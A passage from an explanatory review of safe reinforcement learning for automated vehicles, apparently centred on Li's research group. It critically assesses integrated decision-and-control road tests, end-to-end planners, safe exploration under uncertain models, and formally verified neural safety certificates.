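| Computing time, upper quantile | 5.81 ms | 73.99 ms | 4.91 ms |
| Comfort index (lower is smoother) | 1.84 | 1.41 | 3.21 |

The system computed and drove faster than the rule-based planner, but the rule-based planner gave a smoother ride. The two were equally safe in this test, though zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

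The model-free policy was a weak baseline. It received 100 points for passing safely and lost 100 for a collision, and the paper mentions no penalty for running a red light. Its 31 collisions show that this reward was inadequate, but they do not establish that end-to-end RL cannot drive safely.

The group then tested the networks in a real car, a Changan CS55, at a real junction. For legal reasons, the other vehicles and the traffic lights existed only in a simulator, which received the car's measured position and returned the surrounding traffic. The car made nine runs, three for each manoeuvre, and the group reported no collisions or broken traffic rules. Each decision took less than 15 milliseconds. The runs tested the steering, computing speed and model of the car's motion, but not the car's ability to perceive other road users or cope with real drivers' behaviour.

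Two further tests added disturbances during left turns. In one, the researchers added random errors to the car's measurements at seven levels, including zero. At the highest level, the errors in other vehicles' positions had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The driving hardly changed up to level 3. Beyond that, the steering fluctuated more, but the car stayed stable. In the other test, a person twice turned the steering wheel the wrong way, and the system corrected the car's course each time.

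### Adding pedestrians, cyclists and real traffic

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles*, keep the candidate paths and the two networks but change how the system represents traffic. A network of this kind needs an input of fixed length, and a simple way to provide one is to list the nearest eight vehicles, four cyclists and four pedestrians in order of distance. With such a list, the input changes abruptly when two pedestrians swap places in the order, even though little has changed on the road.

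They solve this with a third network that converts each road user into a list of 155 numbers. The system adds these lists together, so the order no longer matters and the number of road users can vary. They also gave pedestrians and cyclists larger safety margins than cars.

In 100 simulated runs, this version had one collision, compared with eight for the version with the ordered list and two for a rule-based driver. The improvement over the ordered list is probably real, but the difference from the rule-based driver is too small to mean much. This version took an average of 24.46 seconds to pass, compared with 66.18 for the rule-based driver. Ren and colleagues explain the learned policy by comparing it with MPC on one randomly chosen left turn, where the actions differed only slightly. Their change makes the input harder to read, because the policy now receives a sum over all road users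 instead of a position for each.

In *Integrated Decision and Control for High-Level Automated Vehicles by Mixed Policy Gradient* (2022), Guan, Tang and colleagues address this by giving each road user an *attention weight* between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the system multiplies each road user's list of numbers by its weight before adding the lists together. On the engineer's display, a darker red means a higher weight. During one left turn in a road test, the car in front was darkest at first. An oncoming car then received all of the weight while the test car stopped to let it pass.

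These displays are useful, but a weight does not measure how strongly a road user affected the decision, because a small weight can multiply large numbers. The paper's proof that the encoding can preserve all the information about traffic uses lists divided by the weights, so the weights cancel out. Trained networks may not behave this way. A more direct test would be to remove one road user from the input and see whether the action changes.

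The 2022 paper also aims at what it calls self-evolution, in which the system improves from data instead of rules written by people. The original system learned only from its built-in model, so errors in the model limited how well it could drive. The new algorithm combines that model with recorded experience and counts costs beyond a fixed horizon, discounting later ones. That experience came from a simulator, so the road test does not show a car improving from its own driving. Learning from data also complicates the MPC check, because if the policy and MPC disagree, the policy may be wrong, or it may have learned something the model leaves out.

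For the road test, the group worked with the ride-hailing company DiDi. They replaced DiDi's prediction, planning and control modules in a Volvo XC60 with their own system, and kept its perception, positioning and maps. The car drove through 32 designed scenarios at a real junction with real vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It had no safety violations, broke no traffic rules and took 32.19 seconds on average to pass through the junction. Computing took 13.12 milliseconds.

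This is much stronger evidence than the 2021 road test, because the car had to perceive and respond to physical road users. But in the scenario the paper describes in detail, the researchers set in advance who would give way to whom. Thirty-two scenarios are also too few to estimate a collision rate. Since no other system drove the same scenarios, this test cannot show how much the data helped.

### The turn to end-to-end driving

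More recent work points away from this design. The 2025 review by Li, Jiang and colleagues, *汽车智能驾驶技术发展与趋势展望* ("Development and Outlook of Intelligent Driving Technology"), treats end-to-end systems as a separate category alongside hardware and functional software. Tsinghua University's *Institute of Intelligent Vehicles and Smart Mobility* (2025), a page from Li's school, reports that companies including the carmaker GAC and Horizon Robotics have put its end-to-end driving research into vehicles for tests on open roads. It gives no test results and does not name the researchers.

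The clearest evidence from Li's own group is *FAST* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, June 2026), a paper on faster training, again written with DiDi. Its corresponding authors are Li and Yang Guan, the lead author of the original system. *FAST* uses RL to fine-tune a single pre-trained planner, a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), and describes no separate stages for drawing candidate paths, choosing one and tracking it.

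Safety has also moved from the constraints into the reward, a weighted sum of terms for safety, traffic rules, route-following and comfort. This is close to what the 2021 paper criticised in end-to-end RL. A weighted sum lets the policy accept more risk in return for gains such as better progress along the route, unless the safety weight is high enough to prevent it. The discount factor is 0.8, so a collision ten steps ahead counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one.

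The paper contributes a faster training method. When one of several parallel simulations ends early, for example in a crash, a simple training system restarts them all. FAST instead fills the finished simulation with dummy data, which the learner ignores, and restarts only when enough have ended. This made training 1.78 to 2 times as fast as running one simulation at a time.

Wang and colleagues then checked in simulation whether the faster training had made the driving worse, using recordings of difficult situations in which a human had taken over from DiDi's system. Out of 4,616 collision tests, the policy from the faster method passed 31 that the one from the slower method failed, and failed 38 that the other passed. This difference could be due to chance, although the confidence interval allows for a failure rate up to half a percentage point higher with the faster method. The paper does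 not report how often either policy collided, so these figures only compare the two training methods and don't show how safe the planner is.

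## What the guarantees assume about the real world

Feasible policy iteration and the group's driving system both learn before they control a real machine, so crashes during training do no harm. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, which Li wrote with Yujie Yang and Zhilong Zheng, calls this *offline training and online implementation*. The alternative is *simultaneous online training and implementation*, where the learner controls the real machine while it is still learning, so every intermediate policy has to be safe.

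The paper argues that robots and cars need the online mode because engineers rarely have a perfect simulator. The physics is complicated and data for any particular task are scarce, so a policy trained offline will meet conditions that its simulator does not reproduce. This is a good reason to want online learning, but it isn't necessary, because an engineer can also train offline against a range of possible machines and accept a more cautious policy. Real data can narrow that range, which allows the policy to be less cautious.

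### Exploring without violations

A learner that knows nothing about a machine would have to have accidents to find out what causes them. The paper's method, safe equilibrium exploration, therefore starts from an *uncertain model*, which lists every possible next state for each state and action. The model doesn't assign probabilities to these states, so an unlikely one counts as much as a likely one.

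The learner may act only inside a *feasible zone*, which is a set of state-action pairs. A pair can belong to the zone only if its state is within the safety limits and every next state on its list also has an action in the zone. The zone includes actions because a state can be safe with one action and not with another. For example, the braking car at 20 m/s can stop within 21 m only if it brakes fully, so with 21 m left, that state belongs in the zone with full braking but not with coasting.

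The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every pair in that zone, and use the results to cross next states off the model's lists.

For a pair that the learner has tried, only the observed next state stays on the list. For all other pairs, the learner relies on *Lipschitz continuity*, which limits how much the result can differ between similar pairs:

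distance between next states ≤ L × distance between state-action pairs

Suppose a cart can stand at position 0, 1, 2 or 3 on a track, and position 3 is over the edge. The only action is to pull the cart back. In reality, this moves it back one position, or leaves it at 0 if it is already there. The engineer knows what the action does at 0, is unsure about the other positions, and sets L to 2.

| Stage | Possible results from 1 | Possible results from 2 | Positions in the zone |
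|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 or 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1 |
| After trying 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| After trying 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |

At first the cart might go over the edge from position 2, so the learner tries only 0 and 1. It finds that pulling back from 1 leads to 0. Because position 2 is one step from position 1, pulling back from 2 can leave the cart at most two steps from 0, which rules out 3. The cart would then end up at 1 or stay at 2, and neither breaks the limit, so the learner adds position 2 to the zone.

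If the engineer had set L to 3, the learner could not have ruled out position 3. Exploration would have stopped with only 0 and 1 in the zone, even though position 2 is safe. The paper calls any such end point an *equilibrium*, meaning that the zone is the largest the model allows and more data from the zone can't make the model any less uncertain.

Earlier methods also alternated between collecting data and enlarging a safe region. The new paper examines how far this process can go and proves that the region can grow only if the model becomes less uncertain outside it. Since all the data come from inside the region, reducing that uncertainty requires some assumption about continuity.

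### Proofs, approximations and results

To find the largest zone, the algorithm adapts the constraint decay function from feasible policy iteration. It now assumes the worst next state on every list. For a state x within the limits,

G(x, u) = γ · max over x′ of [min over u′ of G(x′, u′)]

where x′ ranges over the listed next states. If x already breaks the limit, G is 1. The zone consists of the pairs for which G is 0. At the start of the cart example, G is γ at position 2, because the worst listed result is an immediate violation, and 0 at positions 0 and 1.

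The researchers prove that the lists never get longer and that the zone never shrinks. If a round changes neither, the process has reached an equilibrium, which happens after finitely many rounds when there are finitely many states and actions. They do not prove that the final zone contains everything that is truly safe, and for the cart with L = 3 it doesn't. If the safe states form separate regions, exploration will probably stay in the one where it started.

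The second step is only approximate in practice. An exact update would keep a next state only if it fits into at least one complete model. A complete model has one next state for every pair, and every two entries satisfy the continuity condition. Checking for such a model amounts to the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all connected to each other. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper treats the exact update as equally hard, although it doesn't prove this for the special networks that arise here.

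The practical algorithm compares only two pairs at a time. It removes a next state if all the results listed for another pair are too far away. It keeps everything the exact update would keep, so the approximation can make the zone smaller but not less safe.

The researchers tested the algorithm in simulation on three tasks. In the double integrator task, the controller pushes a point along a line, and in the unicycle task, the unicycle has to avoid a rectangular obstacle. The last column of the table compares the final zone with the largest zone possible if the learner knew the true dynamics.

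| Task | State variables | State-action pairs | Rounds | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 6,355 | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3,087 | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 35,805 | 10 | 96% |

The learner had no violations on any task. For the pendulum, the researchers cannot tell whether no safe exploration could have reached the missing 48% or whether the approximate update lost it.

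The zero violations confirm that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test the assumptions. For the double integrator, the researchers built the initial model by taking the true next state and adding all the states around it, so every list included the true next state from the start. They also knew the true value of L.

The size of the zone the learner found depended heavily on these choices. The true L for the double integrator is 1.73. With L set to 1.90, the learner still found the whole zone, but with L set to 2.00 it found only 1% of it. For the pendulum, raising L from 3 to 4 cut the share found from 52% to 9%. For the double integrator, the learner also needed exact knowledge of the dynamics for a small set of states near rest. When it had this knowledge only for the resting state, it found 0.04% of the zone. It did not need this knowledge for the unicycle,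 because the states at one end of the unicycle's area were easy to recognise as safe.

### The assumptions in traffic

**Deterministic dynamics.** One trial is enough to learn what a state-action pair does only if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose pulling the cart back from position 1 sometimes fails and leaves it there. After one successful trial, the learner would cross failure off its list of possible results and then wrongly rule out an accident from position 2. This problem arises all the time in traffic, where a driver may give way once but not the next time, in a situation that looks identical to the car's sensors. An engineer could keep every possible reaction on the list, but then observing other drivers would no longer shorten it.

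**The guarantees assume that the prior model contains the system's true behavior.** This seems achievable for the car's own motion. The paper suggests setting ranges for quantities such as mass and friction, which an engineer can measure. Where the physics is unknown, it suggests statistical models whose error ranges contain the truth with high probability, but then the safety guarantee also holds only with high probability.

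The behavior of other road users is harder to bound. A list that includes the hardest possible braking by the car in front forces the learner to keep a very large gap, as in the group's car-following simulation. If the engineer leaves out such braking, the list may not contain what actually happens. The paper points out that a wrong model can still be safe if it is pessimistic enough, but checking this requires knowing the true dynamics.

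The guarantees assume known continuity, but small differences on the road can have large effects. A tyre that moves from dry road onto ice loses most of its grip, and a driver approaching an amber light may stop if slightly further away but drive on if slightly nearer. L has to be large enough to cover such jumps, and the experiments show how quickly a large L stops exploration.

The researchers recommend starting with an L that is too high and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. But the engineer doesn't know the true value, and a larger zone looks like success even if L is too low. They also describe estimating L from the steepest changes in recorded data. This can show that a value is too low, but not that it is high enough for states the data doesn't cover.

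The paper also assumes that the learner can start in any state. This is easy in a simulator and partly possible on a test track. On a public road, nobody can arrange for a car to meet every combination of speeds and distances.

Computing time is another obstacle. The algorithm goes through all state-action pairs, and the bound on its running time grows with the cube of their number. Adding one vehicle with 20 positions and 20 speeds would multiply the number of pairs by 400 and the bound by at least 64 million. The researchers suggest replacing the lists and the function G with neural networks, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate those networks are.

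### Checking a learned certificate

The certificates that the group trains offline have the same problem. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* says that learned reachability functions "often lack formal guarantees" because training is imperfect and both the data and the size of the networks are limited.

More training does not necessarily help, because a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from. The same loss of information makes a cost limit of zero fail in practice. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this problem a *safety paradox* in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, another paper Li co-authored, and prove that the bound on the network's error gets worse as the share of violations falls. Their remedy is to train a second policy that stays close to the first but causes as many violations as it can. This makes sense in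 a simulator, but a learner on a real car must not cause violations deliberately.

Another approach is to prove that the finished network is correct. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, do this for a policy that is already fixed. The network V, like any feasibility function, is zero or below where a state counts as safe. The certificate is valid if two conditions hold for every such state:

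- The state itself is within the safety limits.
- The policy's next state also counts as safe.

Together these conditions guarantee safety forever, but a single state that violates either one, called a *counterexample*, invalidates the certificate. Random tests can easily miss such a state.

Their method first trains V in the usual way, then searches for many counterexamples at once and retrains the network on them. When the search stops finding any, a solver runs an exact check. An exact check is possible because each neuron in these networks either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, so the network is made of linear pieces. The solver uses *mixed-integer linear programming*, which can search all the pieces and either find a counterexample or prove that none exists. If it finds one, training resumes.

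In the table below, the time covers retraining and all the checks on an ordinary eight-core processor. A state is safe if the policy stays safe when started from it, and the share of safe states kept is the fraction of such states that the certificate also counts as safe.

| Task | State variables | Time | Safe states kept | Equations in the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 94% | exact |
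| Pendulum | 2 | 35 s | 96% | approximate |
| Unicycle | 3 | 187 s | 91% | approximate |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 186 s | 75% | exact |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 58 s | 91% | approximate |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 255 s | 40% | approximate |
| Point mass | 4 | 370 s | 59% | approximate |
| Robot dog | 5 | 646 s | 87% | approximate |
| Robot arm | 6 | 859 s | 40% | approximate |

The method produced a verified certificate for all nine tasks, largely because of two additions. One reduces the number of linear pieces by discouraging neurons from switching on or off between neighbouring states. The quadrotor task did not finish within two hours without this addition, but with it the final check took 2.9 seconds.

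The other addition stops the safe region from shrinking too far. Retraining on counterexamples tends to make the network reject more and more states, and a certificate that rejects every state is valid but useless. This happened with the robot arm until the researchers also trained the network to accept states that lead into the safe region in one step.

Other researchers had used an unverified network as a safety filter on a real robot dog. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this network classified as safe, but from which the policy broke the limit. Their own verified network correctly rejected that state.

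The proofs cover less than the table may suggest. The solver can handle only functions made of linear pieces, so the researchers replaced nonlinear dynamics and safety limits with small neural networks. For seven of the nine tasks, the proof therefore applies to an approximation of the task. The researchers say this does not make the tasks less useful as a benchmark, which is fair, but a controller for a real machine would also need a bound on the difference between the approximation and the machine.

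The method is not guaranteed to work on larger systems either. Yang and colleagues list several ways it can fail, including checks that take too long and safe regions that disappear, and expect these problems to get worse as the number of state variables rises. A junction with 16 other road users, each described by two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, already has 64 variables. The certificates in the table come from networks with only 64 hidden neurons.

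Other researchers' work on this includes *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using an advanced network verifier for control. Yang and colleagues chose the more basic solver because it works better on networks as small as theirs.

Kushwaha and Biron (2025) reach similar conclusions about the wider field in an outside review, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. They consider such certificates promising, but find that they often make policies overcautious, require much more computation as the number of variables grows, and are hard to apply when the controller cannot observe the whole state. They add that unmodelled dynamics, sensor noise and outside disturbances can lead to violations even when the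 guarantee holds in theory.

Sensor noise can cause a failure even when the certificate is perfect. At 20 m/s, a braking car 20.9 m from the obstacle is just too close to stop. If its sensor reads 21.2 m, the certificate will correctly classify the measured state as safe, and the car will crash. An engineer can prevent this by adding a margin as large as the worst sensor error, if that error is known.
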